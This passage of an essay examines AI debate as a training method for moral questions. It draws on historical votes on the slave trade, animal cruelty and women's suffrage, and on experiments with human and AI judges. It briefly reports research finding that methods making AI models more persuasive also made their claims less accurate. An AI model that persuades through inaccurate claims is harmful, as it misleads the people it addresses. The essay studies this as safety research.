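On 17 March 1788, an audience at La Belle Assemblée decided that women's abilities entitled them to university honors, the vote and seats in Parliament. This was 140 years before British women could vote on the same terms as men. La Belle Assemblée had the patronage of "several Ladies of Distinction," charged half a crown, five times the usual sixpence, and let women speak in veils. A notice of the debate praises its "wit, elegance, and pleasantry," so some of the audience may have treated the question as a joke.

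That September, the School of Eloquence decided that women who campaigned in elections deserved praise rather than censure. But in December the audience at Coachmakers Hall voted that women could not acquire as much wisdom and knowledge as men. These are the only known decisions from the four years that bear closely on women's political standing, and only the first is about elections. In March 1789 the Westminster Forum also decided to let women vote in its debates, which suggests they had not been voting there before.

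None of the debate questions in these years, or in 1790, was about cruelty to animals. The closest was whether it was more absurd to think that women have no souls or that animals are immortal, which two societies debated over three evenings in 1789. No result survives. Audiences condemned the brutality of boxing in 1788 and 1790, so cruelty interested them, but the notices give no sign that anyone asked them to consider the bulls and dogs made to fight for sport. Early defenders of animals didn't lose before these audiences, because nobody put their case to a vote.

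The clearest defeat of a position that later won acceptance concerned capital punishment. In January 1788 the Westminster Forum debated whether it was just to execute people for any crime except murder. British law then prescribed death for some two hundred offenses, many of them thefts. The audience decided that other crimes also deserved death, though nobody in the room was likely to lose money by voting the other way. By the 1860s Parliament had confined the death penalty almost entirely to murder and treason.

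Votes on religious liberty changed from one debate to the next. In May 1788 most of the audience at Coachmakers Hall thought it disgraceful to deny Roman Catholics liberties that other denominations enjoyed. That November the hall voted against equal civil liberty for every denomination, but in October 1789 a great majority supported repealing the laws that kept Protestant Dissenters out of public office. Parliament repealed those laws in 1828. A developer who had collected only one of these verdicts would have learned little about what Londoners thought, and might have trained a debater on the vote against equal liberty.

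### The House of Commons

The Commons heard much longer debates than the public did and voted on bills that could become law. The table lists the main Commons votes on the slave trade, cruelty to animals and women's suffrage.

| Year | Proposal | For reform | Against | Share for reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1791 | Stop importing slaves into the British West Indies | 88 | 163 | 35% |
| 1792 | Abolish the slave trade at once rather than gradually | 125 | 193 | 39% |
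| 1796 | Abolish the slave trade | 70 | 74 | 49% |
| 1807 | Abolish the slave trade | 283 | 16 | 95% |
| 1800 | Ban bull-baiting | 41 | 43 | 49% |
| 1802 | Ban bull-baiting | 51 | 64 | 44% |
| 1809 | Punish wanton cruelty to animals | 27 | 37 | 42% |
| 1822 | Punish cruelty to cattle, horses and sheep | 29 | 18 | 62% |
| 1867 | Extend the new voting rights to women | 73 | 196 | 27% |

William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament to abolish the slave trade, lost the vote of April 1791 by almost two to one. A month later, the audience at Coachmakers Hall voted almost unanimously for the same cause. The managers advertised that several members of the Commons had attended that debate, so some people may have voted both times.

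By 1791, committees had spent two years questioning witnesses about the voyages and the plantations, so MPs did not lack information. Many opponents of abolition conceded that the slave trade was ugly, but argued that the colonies would collapse without it or that France would take it over. One of them, Thomas Grosvenor, admitted that it was not an amiable trade, but said that a butcher's trade was not amiable either, and a mutton chop was still a very good thing. He expected his listeners to find it absurd to give up mutton, and to conclude that they need not give up the slave trade either. Alice could use the same comparison against Bob in the debate about chicken sheds.

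The vote of April 1792 is harder to classify. The House seemed about to reject Wilberforce's motion again when Henry Dundas, the Home Secretary, proposed adding the word "gradually." Members accepted the change by 193 to 125 and then passed the amended motion by 230 to 85, so nearly three quarters of those voting agreed that the trade should end someday. Historians still argue about whether Dundas rescued abolition or delayed it. The Commons later chose 1796 as the end date, but the House of Lords put off its own decision, and the trade continued past that date.

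In 1792, "abolish it gradually" beat both "abolish it now" and "keep it." A compromise behaves the same way in free-choice debate, where "acceptable, if the birds get twice the space" might beat both answers about chickens. A debater trained on the verdicts of 1792 would have learned to recommend gradual abolition, which was better than defending the slave trade but made no difference to the people on the ships over the next fifteen years.

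In 1796 Wilberforce's bill to abolish the slave trade lost by four votes. He complained that enough of his supporters to carry it had been at the opera that evening. A reward that depended only on who won would have been the same for this defeat as for the one in 1791, when he lost by 75 votes.

By 1807 opposition to abolition had nearly disappeared. Some members had changed their minds, and a hundred Irish members, many of whom favored abolition, had joined the House in 1801. The argument had also changed. In 1806 the abolitionists had supported a ban on British ships carrying slaves to foreign colonies, which they presented largely as a way to hurt France in the war. Members who would not act against the national interest for the sake of Africans could support the ban on those grounds, and it removed a large part of the trade before the main vote.

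Abolition was popular outside Parliament well before 1807. In 1792 the Commons received 519 petitions against the slave trade, with around 390,000 names, and only a handful supporting it. Few of the signers could have voted in an election. Like the debating audiences, the petitioners were not a random sample. But abolition lost in 1792 before a few hundred legislators elected by a small minority of men, and it would be misleading to call that losing before "its contemporaries".

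### Laughing at the animals

In bull-baiting, people tied a bull to a stake and set dogs on it. A bill to ban it lost by two votes in 1800, and another lost by thirteen in 1802. Wilberforce and some other abolitionists supported these bills while their own campaign was stalled. Very little money depended on the outcome. William Windham, the leading opponent, thought the matter too small for Parliament. He also pointed out that the bill would take a sport from the poor while the gentlemen who supported it went on hunting foxes.

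Windham was right that many reformers objected to baiting while accepting hunting, shooting and fishing. He was exposing a double standard, much as one debater does in Irving's example about names on résumés. But a judge who notices that baiting and hunting are alike can consistently oppose both or allow both, and in 1800 most members preferred to allow both.

In 1809 Thomas Erskine, a former Lord Chancellor, persuaded the Lords to pass a wider bill against wanton cruelty, but the Commons rejected it. In 1821 the Commons passed a bill by Richard Martin, an Irish member, to protect horses, but the Lords rejected it. When somebody in the Commons suggested protecting donkeys as well, the House laughed so hard that a reporter could not hear what came next. Another member said that Martin would want a law for dogs next, and the House laughed again when someone cried "cats".

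Martin's act of 1822 was the first national law against cruelty to animals, but it left out dogs, cats and, as the courts interpreted it, bulls. Parliament did not ban baiting until 1835. Attendance was very low throughout, and in 1809 and 1822 fewer than one member in ten voted, compared with nearly half in the slave-trade votes of 1791 and 1807. The absent members therefore did not reject the arguments after hearing them, though those who attended and laughed probably did, to the extent that they could hear them.

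The share of votes for protecting animals also fell, from 49% in 1800 to 42% in 1809. The votes were on different bills and the groups of voters were small and changing, so the decline may mean little. Still, nobody in 1809 could have predicted from the trend that reform would soon succeed.

*Cruel Sports*, an essay against hunting and shooting for amusement, criticizes the House of Lords for rejecting a bill against pigeon-shooting that the Commons had passed in 1883. It treats the Commons vote as a sign that public opinion was ahead of the law.

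### Mill's amendment

In May 1867, the philosopher John Stuart Mill, then a member of Parliament, moved to replace "man" with "person" in a bill to let more men vote. He lost 196 to 73. Mill had argued the case himself, at length, before a fairly full House, so this defeat is much closer to a lost debate than the animal votes are. The result encouraged his supporters, who had expected fewer votes.

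Everyone who voted was a man elected by other men. That must explain part of the result, but 73 of these men voted for the change. Women also disagreed about suffrage, and some campaigned against it. A panel that included women would probably have been more likely to side with Mill, though no one can say by how much.

Decades later, at the height of the campaign for women's suffrage, all-male audiences were still voting both ways. According to 100 Radley Objects' *The Debating Society in action*, the boys of Radley College, an English boarding school, rejected women's suffrage by 14 votes to 6 in 1908 and supported the movement by 7 to 6 in 1910. In 1913 the society's lower house rejected it and its upper house supported it by 8 to 4. These votes are far too small to measure national opinion, but they show how much a verdict can depend on the audience.

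### Judges who never decided

The Valladolid dispute of 1550–51 looks like the ideal historical test because judges heard two learned opponents argue a moral question. Charles V, who ruled Spain and its American territories, halted new conquests and asked a panel of theologians, lawyers and officials whether Spain could justly make war on Indigenous peoples before preaching Christianity to them.

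Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda defended war against the Indians. He argued that they were natural slaves in Aristotle's sense, meaning people who needed others to govern them, and that war would punish idolatry, save victims of human sacrifice and make preaching easier. Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar and former bishop in Mexico, replied that they were rational people with governments of their own, and that Christians should convert them by peaceful persuasion. Sepúlveda spoke for about three hours. Las Casas then read aloud from a manuscript for five days. They appeared separately, so neither could question the other. Domingo de Soto, one of the judges, prepared a summary for his colleagues.

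The panel met again in 1551 but broke up without a collective decision, and both debaters claimed to have won. Several years later, officials were still asking individual judges for written opinions. At least one judge, Anaya, approved of conquest as a way to spread the faith.

The Valladolid dispute ended without a verdict, although people sometimes say Las Casas lost. In 1573 the crown told its officials to speak of "pacification" instead of "conquest," which was partly a change of vocabulary. Without a verdict, the dispute could not have supplied a verdict-based reward for training. If a developer had forced the judges to choose, the result would have depended on opinions that most of them never wrote down or that have since been lost.

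In 1688 four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, petitioned against slavery, arguing that it broke the rule of treating others as one would wish to be treated. Their local meeting thought the subject too weighty to decide and passed it upward, and the highest regional meeting declined to rule on it. The Quakers of that region did not forbid their members to own slaves until almost ninety years later. When judges can decline to decide, the most unwelcome claims may never be recorded as defeats. The London votes are also limited evidence, because they began only after abolitionists had organized a national campaign, and a London audience in 1688 might well have voted differently.

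### Why they lost

Money explains much of the resistance to abolishing the slave trade. The one known loss in the London halls came on a question about national interest, and in Parliament even some opponents of abolition admitted that the trade was cruel. Judges with nothing at stake might have decided differently, so this defeat is weak evidence against debate before a neutral panel. But a neutral panel may be hard to find for the chicken question, since most people buy chicken and would pay more for it if the sheds closed. Each judge would have much less at stake than a planter did, but nearly all would share that stake, so a majority vote wouldn't cancel out the bias.

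Few of these defeats happened because the judges lacked a fact that one side could supply, which is when debate should work best. Missing facts mattered in the halls, where people heard firsthand accounts and saw the iron mask, and probably at Valladolid, since Sepúlveda had never been to America. But the Commons had volumes of testimony about the slave trade in 1791, and everyone in 1800 already knew that dogs hurt bulls.

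Except perhaps in the debating halls, the people or animals with the most to lose had no vote when these bodies ruled against them or failed to rule. No enslaved person sat in the Commons, no Indigenous person sat on Charles V's panel, and no woman could vote on Mill's amendment. A different panel might fix this for people, though that is more about the choice of judges than about debate. Animals can't serve on a panel, so this remedy isn't available to them.

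In the remaining defeats, the conclusion itself seemed wrong or ridiculous to people who understood it. The clearest cases are the laughter at Martin's donkeys and the 1788 vote to keep executing people for crimes short of murder. Mill's amendment is partly such a case. Premise 3 depends on cases like these, which are fewer and less famous than the usual appeal to slavery suggests.

Legislators rejected abolition of the slave trade until 1807, animal protection until 1822, and women's suffrage in 1867 and for decades afterwards. But as far as anyone can tell, abolition did not lose before the Londoners who paid to hear the slave trade debated from 1789 onward. Debaters trained in 1791 on verdicts from Coachmakers Hall would probably have learned to argue for abolition, while debaters trained on verdicts from the House of Commons, collected a month earlier and about two miles away, would have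 learned to argue against it.

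## Can argument move judges away from a moral belief they already hold?

Argument can sometimes move judges away from a moral belief. The best evidence on a moral question comes from university classes, where a reading and a discussion persuaded some students that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, and they then bought less meat. Two experiments with AI debates used factual questions instead, because the researchers needed to know which answers were right. They recorded the judges' beliefs beforehand, and fewer than half of the judges who began with the wrong answer changed their minds.

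### Belief bias

Belief bias is easiest to see in logic puzzles. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, asked people whether conclusions followed from premises. One valid argument was that nothing nutritional is inexpensive and some vitamin tablets are inexpensive, so some vitamin tablets are not nutritional. People accepted only 56% of the valid arguments whose conclusions they found hard to believe, but 71% of the invalid arguments whose conclusions they found easy to believe.

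This is bad news for Alice, who has to argue that the chicken sheds are wrong before judges who think they are fine. But logic still mattered. Making an argument valid raised acceptance by 46 percentage points when the conclusion was unbelievable (from 10% to 56%), but by only 18 points when it was believable (from 71% to 89%). People seem to check an argument more carefully when they dislike its conclusion, which helps a debater whose argument holds up. Moral arguments are usually easier to resist than syllogisms, because a judge can reject a premise.

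Irving and colleagues list five possible remedies for belief bias, including a majority vote and giving more weight to better judges. They cite Stanovich and West, who could partly predict belief bias from tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness, and Torrens, who found less of it in people who were good at imagining alternative versions of the premises. A developer could use tests like these without knowing the answer to any moral question. Irving and colleagues also suggest finding good judges by comparing them with the majority. For late-accepted claims, this would be a mistake because it would remove the judges who accept the claim early.

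Judges might also do better under different conditions, although the evidence is mixed. Two of the studies that Irving and colleagues cite found that time pressure affects belief bias, and another did not. One of the cited studies found less belief bias in people feeling strong negative emotions, which might be a reason to show judges what the sheds look like. Kahan found that people score higher on science tests when asked what they know instead of what they believe. Judges of moral debates might similarly be asked who argued better instead of who was right, but that would change what the reward measures.

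The remaining remedies are to train the judges, and to find out which questions people judge badly and not rely on their verdicts on those questions. Both require a way to tell when a judge has made a mistake.

Beliefs also predict who wins debates outside the laboratory. In *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, Durmus and Cardie (2018) studied a website where users debated each other and other users voted. In predicting which debater a voter would favor, the voter's declared political and religious outlook mattered more than the debaters' language. *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* (2020) cites this among several findings that audiences' beliefs matter, along with evidence that a debater's skill, estimated from past debates, also helps predict success.

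These results leave open whether the debates changed anyone's mind. A debate could move every voter a little toward one side while the voters' outlooks remained the best predictor of how they differ from each other. The language measures may also have been a poor guide to argument quality. A better test would record what each judge thinks before and after the debate.

### Judges who begin with the wrong answer

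For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics as judges. They assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles. One was that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question them. In a comparison condition called consultancy, one copy argued for a side chosen at random. Each format had 448 sessions.

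Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Debate helped the skeptics (62% to 69%) about as much as the mainstream group (64% to 71%). However, the skeptics also improved after consultancy, and debate's 4.7-point advantage for them was not statistically significant according to the paper's text, although a figure caption labels it significant.

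The skeptics were also right about most claims before they heard anything, so their average is weak evidence about people who need to change their minds. Judges' initial confidence is more informative. Among judges who began with the wrong answer, 62% of those less than 40% confident in it switched after a debate, compared with only 33% of those at least 70% confident. Many people are very confident that eating chicken is acceptable, so the 33% figure is probably the better guide to the debate about sheds.

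The debaters most often cited conflicting evidence, a technique that two AI raters both detected on about two thirds of the claims. Emotional appeals were rare. Citing conflicting evidence would be less useful to Alice once her debate turned to how much a bird's suffering counts.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose topics on which people have weaker opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments such as supersonic aircraft and the 3D printing of organs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, defended assigned statements for three rounds of up to 100 words each. The five experiments had 507 human participants in total, but only 92 were in the main debate condition.

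Accuracy among those 92 judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. Consultancy again did not help. According to the paper's percentages, 54 of the 92 began with the wrong statement, and 19 of them switched to the right one. Of the 38 who began with the right statement, only 4 switched to the wrong one. Judges who started out wrong were therefore more than three times as likely to switch as judges who started out right, which is good evidence that truth had an advantage in these debates.

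But 35 of the 54 stayed wrong. Carro and colleagues had also asked about each topic in general, for example whether anyone has built reliable supersonic aircraft. The 45 judges with a mistaken general belief chose the true statement 20% of the time before the debate and 44% afterwards. The group was so small that this large improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the real figure after the debate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 59%. Most of these judges still chose the false statement, so a verdict-based reward would have favored the falsehood if the whole panel had resembled them.

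### How many judges can start out opposed?

Average accuracy after a debate depends heavily on how many judges were right to begin with. Let *w* be the share of judges who begin on the wrong side, *c* the share of those whom the debate brings over, and *h* the share of the other judges whom it drives away. The chance that a randomly chosen judge sides with the truth is then

*p* = *w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *h*)

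If almost all judges start with the wrong belief, *p* is close to *c*. The reward then favors the truth only if the debate changes the minds of more than half of them.

The table applies this formula to the rates from both experiments. The last column uses the training formula for free-choice debate, with an evenly split starting model and a penalty weight *b* of 0.05. These figures are extrapolations, since neither experiment had a panel in which 90% of judges began wrong.

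| Judges | Brought over (*c*) | Driven away (*h*) | *p* if 50% begin wrong | *p* if 90% begin wrong | Chance that the trained debater gives the true answer if 90% begin wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues: all judges of the main debates | 35% | 11% | 0.62 | 0.41 | 13% |
| Rahman and colleagues: mainstream judges | 43% | 13% | 0.65 | 0.48 | 38% |
| Rahman and colleagues: judges under 40% confident | 62% | 12% | 0.75 | 0.64 | 94% |
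| Rahman and colleagues: judges at least 70% confident | 33% | 13% | 0.60 | 0.39 | 9% |

At the rates in the top row, a true claim wins most verdicts if fewer than about 73% of judges initially reject it. Debate could therefore produce a majority for a true claim that 60% of people reject at first, but not for one that 90% reject. So premise 3 of the argument against verdict-based rewards, that some true moral claims lose even after a good debate, applies mainly to claims that are very unpopular at the start or whose opponents are unusually hard to persuade.

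Taking a majority vote doesn't change this result much. Carro and colleagues sorted their judges into groups of three after the fact and counted the votes. Groups in which most members had the right general belief reached 83% accuracy after the debate. Groups in which most members had the wrong one reached 42%, or 44% when the researchers gave confident judges more weight. Letting people discuss the debate produced no measurable improvement.

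### AI judges with fixed opinions

AI judges will probably decide most debates in training, so it matters whether argument moves them too. Carro and colleagues tested eight models and got mixed results. When the models relied on their own knowledge, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

The researchers also instructed models to hold a mistaken general belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, but only from 4% correct to 20%. GPT-5.2 became less accurate, falling from 17% to 6%. The paper's title is a little too sweeping, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o both improved significantly when the results for correct and mistaken assigned beliefs are combined. It is also unclear how much this resembles a real change of mind, because the researchers instructed each model to answer from its assigned viewpoint but to revise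 it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The results therefore partly depend on how a model balanced those two instructions.

Rahman and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they had GPT-4o imitate their human judges, using each judge's demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs. The simulated judges were 78.5% accurate after debates, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. However, the two agreed on only 66% of verdicts, when guessing would give 50%. On a moral question, a developer could measure how often simulated judges agree with human ones, but not how often either is right.

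### Arguments about eating meat

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, came close to testing the chicken question. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Each group read an article, could watch a video, and met for a 50-minute discussion. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

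The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Students may say what they think their teachers want to hear, and Singer is one of the best-known critics of eating meat, but politeness toward a teacher does not easily explain the change in purchases.

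In a follow-up by Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), 730 students read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels. Half also watched a film with footage from factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% before the lesson to 54% a few days after it. The film made no detectable difference to opinions, so the argument and discussion may have been enough to change them. Meat again fell as a share of these students' purchases, while it stayed constant among students who had not taken the lesson.

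These studies show that argument can change both opinion and behavior on a moral question that affects people every day. The two results fall on opposite sides of one half, the point where the answer that earns more verdict-based reward changes. A free-choice debater trained with *b* at 0.05 gives the reform answer about 20% of the time if 43% of judges side with reform, and about 69% of the time if 54% do.

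A debate before a general panel is likely to have a smaller effect, for two reasons. First, about a third of these students already agreed with the claim, so it was not one that nearly everyone rejected. Second, the reading argued for only one side, with no equally skilled opponent. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, a lone adviser who argued for the truth persuaded a mistaken judge 75% of the time. In debates, where someone defended the mistake, 43% of mistaken judges in the mainstream group changed to the correct view.

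When a lone adviser argued for a falsehood to a judge who was right, the judge also gave in about half the time. Adding an opponent makes it harder to talk judges out of their beliefs, whether those beliefs are true or mistaken. When most judges already reject a claim, the opponent mainly protects their existing view.

### Influence that arrives too late for the verdict

A judge might vote against Alice and still leave the debate with different opinions. Research on minority influence, which studies how a few people change the views of many, suggests that this happens.

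The classic experiment on minority influence is *Influence of a Consistent Minority on the Responses of a Majority in a Color Perception Task* (1969), by Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux. They showed blue slides to groups of six people, two of whom were actors who called the slides green. The other four said "green" in about 8% of their answers when the actors did so every time, and in about 1% when the actors were inconsistent. Afterwards, participants privately sorted colors into blue and green. Those who had heard the consistent actors called more of the colors green, even if they had never gone along with the actors aloud. Moscovici later theorized that majorities mostly produce public agreement, while minorities produce private changes of mind that may show up later or on related subjects.

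In *Minority Influence* (1994), a meta-analysis of 97 studies, Wood, Lundgren and colleagues found support for part of this theory. Minorities had the clearest effect when people answered privately and the question was only indirectly related to what the minority had argued. They had less effect on direct questions, even private ones. Wood and colleagues suggest this is because people resist aligning themselves with a deviant group. A debate verdict answers a direct question about the disputed claim, so it measures minority influence where it is weakest.

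In Alvaro and Crano's *Indirect Minority Influence* (1997), students read a message against allowing gay people to serve in the military, which the researchers attributed to a minority of their fellow students. The readers' opinions on this hardly changed, but they became less favorable to gun control, which the message had not mentioned. Similarly, a judge could side with Bob about chickens but become more concerned about fish. Alice's argument would have worked, but the reward would count it as a failure. The experiment also shows that indirect influence doesn't always help the views that later generations accept, since acceptance of gay soldiers later grew.

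Carro and colleagues ran something like an indirect test, in which another 89 people read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. For example, a judge might read about American policy on supersonic flights in the 1970s and then answer a question about a plane crash in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, but the final figure was not significantly better than guessing. The researchers conclude that the benefit of debate appears to transfer, because accuracy was about the same as when people were asked about the statement that had been debated. But with groups this small, the difference between the two could plausibly have been 13 to 15 points in either direction. The test also came straight after the debate, so it could not have detected a delayed effect.

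It is unclear how far minority influence applies to AI debate. A judge who reads an anonymous transcript at home doesn't have to side with an unpopular group in front of anyone. That may remove some of the resistance, though Wood and colleagues' finding about private answers suggests that some would remain. The meta-analysis also provides weaker support for delayed effects than the theory would suggest, since its main result is about indirect effects.

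When AI judges confer, being outnumbered could matter more than being right. Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate, and judges in the minority gave up a right answer 26% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 18% of the time. The right answer had the advantage in panels that combined different models and backgrounds, where minority judges gave up a right answer 19% of the time and corrected a wrong one 26% of the time. A developer who lets AI judges confer should therefore probably avoid using copies of one model.

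### Persuasive power works for both sides

Stronger debaters might persuade more of the judges who start out opposed. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems were already more persuasive than debate champions and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

This doesn't mean the AI systems were right more often, because a donation shows only that an appeal worked, not whether the charity deserved the money. In an earlier study of about 77,000 people, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Those models had no opponent to expose their errors, so a debate might reduce the problem.

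When two equally strong systems debate, making both more persuasive helps both sides. It raises *c*, the share of mistaken judges who switch to the correct view, but it can also raise *h*, the share of correct judges who switch to the mistaken one. Bob may also use the added skill to keep mistaken judges from changing their minds. More capable debaters therefore help the truth only if their added skill strengthens true arguments more than false ones. Carro and colleagues' results suggest that it does on factual questions, but nobody has measured whether it does on a moral claim that most people reject.

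### The missing answer key

To measure that advantage, an experimenter would need to know which side is right. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving says that a test of debate on normative questions needs "a source of truth," and offers two ways to get one. The experimenter can use a question where part of the answer is clear, as with the résumés that differ only in the name, or find two experts who agree on an answer and require one of them to argue against it.

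*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists known true answers among the requirements for a good test, and describes an answer experts agree on as only approximately true but good enough for an informative experiment. That standard is reasonable for testing whether debate reduces racial bias in hiring, but it doesn't work for a true claim that people don't yet accept. Once experts and the public agree with the claim, the test no longer includes the resistance it was supposed to measure. While they still disagree with it, the experimenter either leaves it out or marks the wrong answer as correct.

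Both methods fail on the chicken question. A developer could adapt the résumé test by writing two descriptions of a farm that differ only in whether the animals are chickens or dogs. Many judges would condemn only the dog farm, but they would say that the species matters. Alice and Bob are arguing about whether it does, so the developer can't score the difference in verdicts as an error without taking a side.

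An experimenter can't rely on expert agreement either. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, about 48% favored eating both animals and animal products, while about 45% favored vegetarianism or veganism. An experimenter could still find two philosophers who agree that the sheds are wrong and have one of them defend the sheds. But that would only measure how often judges agree with those two philosophers, and choosing two who hold the opposite view would reverse the scoring.

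Carro and colleagues explain in an appendix that they avoided politically polarized subjects because, although people have stronger opinions about them, these subjects often have no answer that a researcher can verify. An experiment on them could show that debate changed people's minds, but not that it improved their judgment. The researchers plan to study such questions in a separate paper, using different measures such as bias and fairness.

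Most remedies for belief bias have to be tested on questions with agreed answers. To check whether training improves judges, or which questions they judge badly, a developer has to compare their verdicts with correct ones. Nobody knows whether judges who do well on such a test also do well on claims that most people reject. A London researcher who built one in 1788 might have left out the question of whether to hang thieves, or scored support for hanging them as the right answer.

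## Does later acceptance show that a rejected position was right?

Later acceptance is some evidence that a rejected position was right, but its strength depends on why people changed their minds. The people who later accepted abolition and women's suffrage were judges too, and they could also have been wrong. Their acceptance alone therefore doesn't let a developer treat the Commons' earlier votes against both as known errors, and it doesn't provide known correct answers to moral questions.

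*Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) argues that calling a change moral progress requires both a standard for what counts as progress and evidence that the change met it. Nihilists, who think that nothing is right or wrong, have no such standard. Skeptics, who think that moral knowledge is impossible, face much the same problem. Everyone else has to choose a standard, and the choice affects whether a verdict-based reward can penalize a true position at all.

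### If there are moral facts

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes about them. A realist who thinks the slave trade was wrong would say its abolition was progress because people came to recognize a fact. On this view, a reward for defending the trade would have penalized debaters for arguing the truth, even if nobody else had ever opposed the trade.

Realists still need a reason to think that later generations see the facts better, and Huemer (2016) offers a historical one in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Every country has outlawed slavery, most have abolished torture, and about half are democracies. Huemer calls this trend broadly liberal, meaning that people have become more committed to equality and individual dignity and less tolerant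 of gratuitous violence and coercion.

He doubts that this happened by chance, because the changes fit one coherent outlook, have gone the same way for centuries and have reached nearly every society. Natural selection is too slow to explain them: American racists didn't start having fewer children in the 1960s. Culture explains why each person holds liberal values, but not why so many cultures moved toward them. Huemer's explanation is that people have a limited ability to recognize moral truths, much as they recognize mathematical ones, and that its effects accumulate:

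1. In any period, a few people are less biased than the rest and notice some of their society's errors.
2. They usually move only a short way from accepted opinion. John Locke defended toleration for other religions but not for atheists.
3. They persuade others, partly because they reason better than the defenders of the status quo and partly because they tend to hold influential positions.
4. The next generation starts from the new position and can see a little further.

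In step 3, Huemer expects that reformers in debate "will tend to come across better than their conservative opponents." If so, true claims should usually win their debates, and premise 3 of the worry about verdict-based rewards would seldom hold. But Huemer's reformers are better reasoners than their opponents, whereas Alice usually has no such advantage because the same model plays both her and Bob. Step 4 also requires judges whose opinions change between debates, so a frozen judge would stop the process after one step.

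Huemer's trend supports some late-accepted claims more than others. It includes the abolition of slavery and women's suffrage, but his definition of liberalism refers to the equality of persons, and none of his examples concerns animals. Alice could say that protecting chickens is the next step. Bob could answer that the trend has always been about people, who now eat far more chicken than they did a century ago.

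Huemer's argument is weakest where it treats agreement between societies as a sign of truth. Countries copied, pressured and conquered one another, and campaigners for women's rights borrowed arguments from campaigners against slavery. Industrialization and wage labor made slavery easier to give up in many places at once. Huemer charts the abolition of slavery in 49 countries, but their verdicts were not independent, and neither are the votes of eleven judges who share a bias.

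The timing of abolition is also a problem. The Germantown Quakers had a good argument against slavery in 1688, so the argument alone can't explain why most abolition came in the nineteenth century. Huemer could reply that moral insight needed economic change before it could have much effect. That is plausible, but then nobody can tell from acceptance alone how much insight contributed.

He also compares moral knowledge with knowledge of the Earth's age. Most people who know that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old couldn't prove it, but they know it because their society has a reliable way of finding out. But scientists can check their methods against predictions that might fail, and nobody has a comparable check on the process that produced modern moral opinion.

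### If progress means a fairer procedure

Constructivists think that moral truth is whatever the right procedure would produce, such as an agreement among well-informed people who all have a say or, on one reading, reflective equilibrium. On this view, a claim that was first rejected and later accepted was right if it survives a fairer or fuller procedure than the one that rejected it. Many women had voted in the election that produced the Parliament of 1928, which gave British women the vote on equal terms with men. A constructivist therefore has some reason to prefer its decision to that of the all-male House that refused women the vote in 1867.

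On this view, a verdict-based reward penalizes truth whenever a panel rejects something the fuller procedure would accept. A developer can address this, for example by giving judges more time or choosing a broader panel.

But somebody has to decide which procedure is fairer. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) examines the idea that using a good method could be part of moral progress, not only a means to it. Its test case is the philosopher Philip Kitcher's "democratic contractualism," in which the ideal is an informed conversation that includes everyone affected. The article proposes studying clear historical examples of moral progress to learn what the ideal procedure looks like, assuming that some of them came close to it.

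This risks circular reasoning. Suppose a developer picks abolition as a clear example of progress, derives a procedure from how it came about, and then cites that procedure to show that abolition was progress. The procedure might still be informative about other disputes, but it can't be evidence for the example it came from.

In the chicken case, the choice of procedure largely determines the answer. If only people take part and each speaks for their own interests, the sheds probably stay open. If every chicken has a human representative with an equal vote, those representatives hold a huge majority and the sheds probably close. To choose between these procedures, a developer needs a view about how much chickens count, which is what Alice and Bob were arguing about.

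### If we have only our own standards

Antirealists, in the sense used here, think that there are no moral facts to discover and no single correct procedure. They need not be nihilists. An antirealist can say that abolition was progress, meaning that it was an improvement by their current standards, and can object strongly to a debater that learned to defend the slave trade. But they can't say that the debater's reward penalized a truth independent of everyone's standards.

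An antirealist has less obvious grounds for objecting to a reward based on today's verdicts, since today's judges mostly share today's standards. One possible objection is that the judges may be inconsistent. Many people condemn dogfighting but buy chicken from crowded sheds, and if they hold a principle that forbids both, a verdict for Bob is a mistake by their own standards. But they could also become consistent by weakening the principle, much as Windham wanted the House to allow both bull-baiting and hunting.

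A more serious difficulty for this view is that whoever wins sets the standard. If defenders of slavery had prevailed everywhere, their descendants would see that history as progress and would be correct by their own standards. An antirealist can consistently accept this and still reject those standards. But then a developer has no reason to prefer the opinions of 2126 to those of 2026 merely because they are later.

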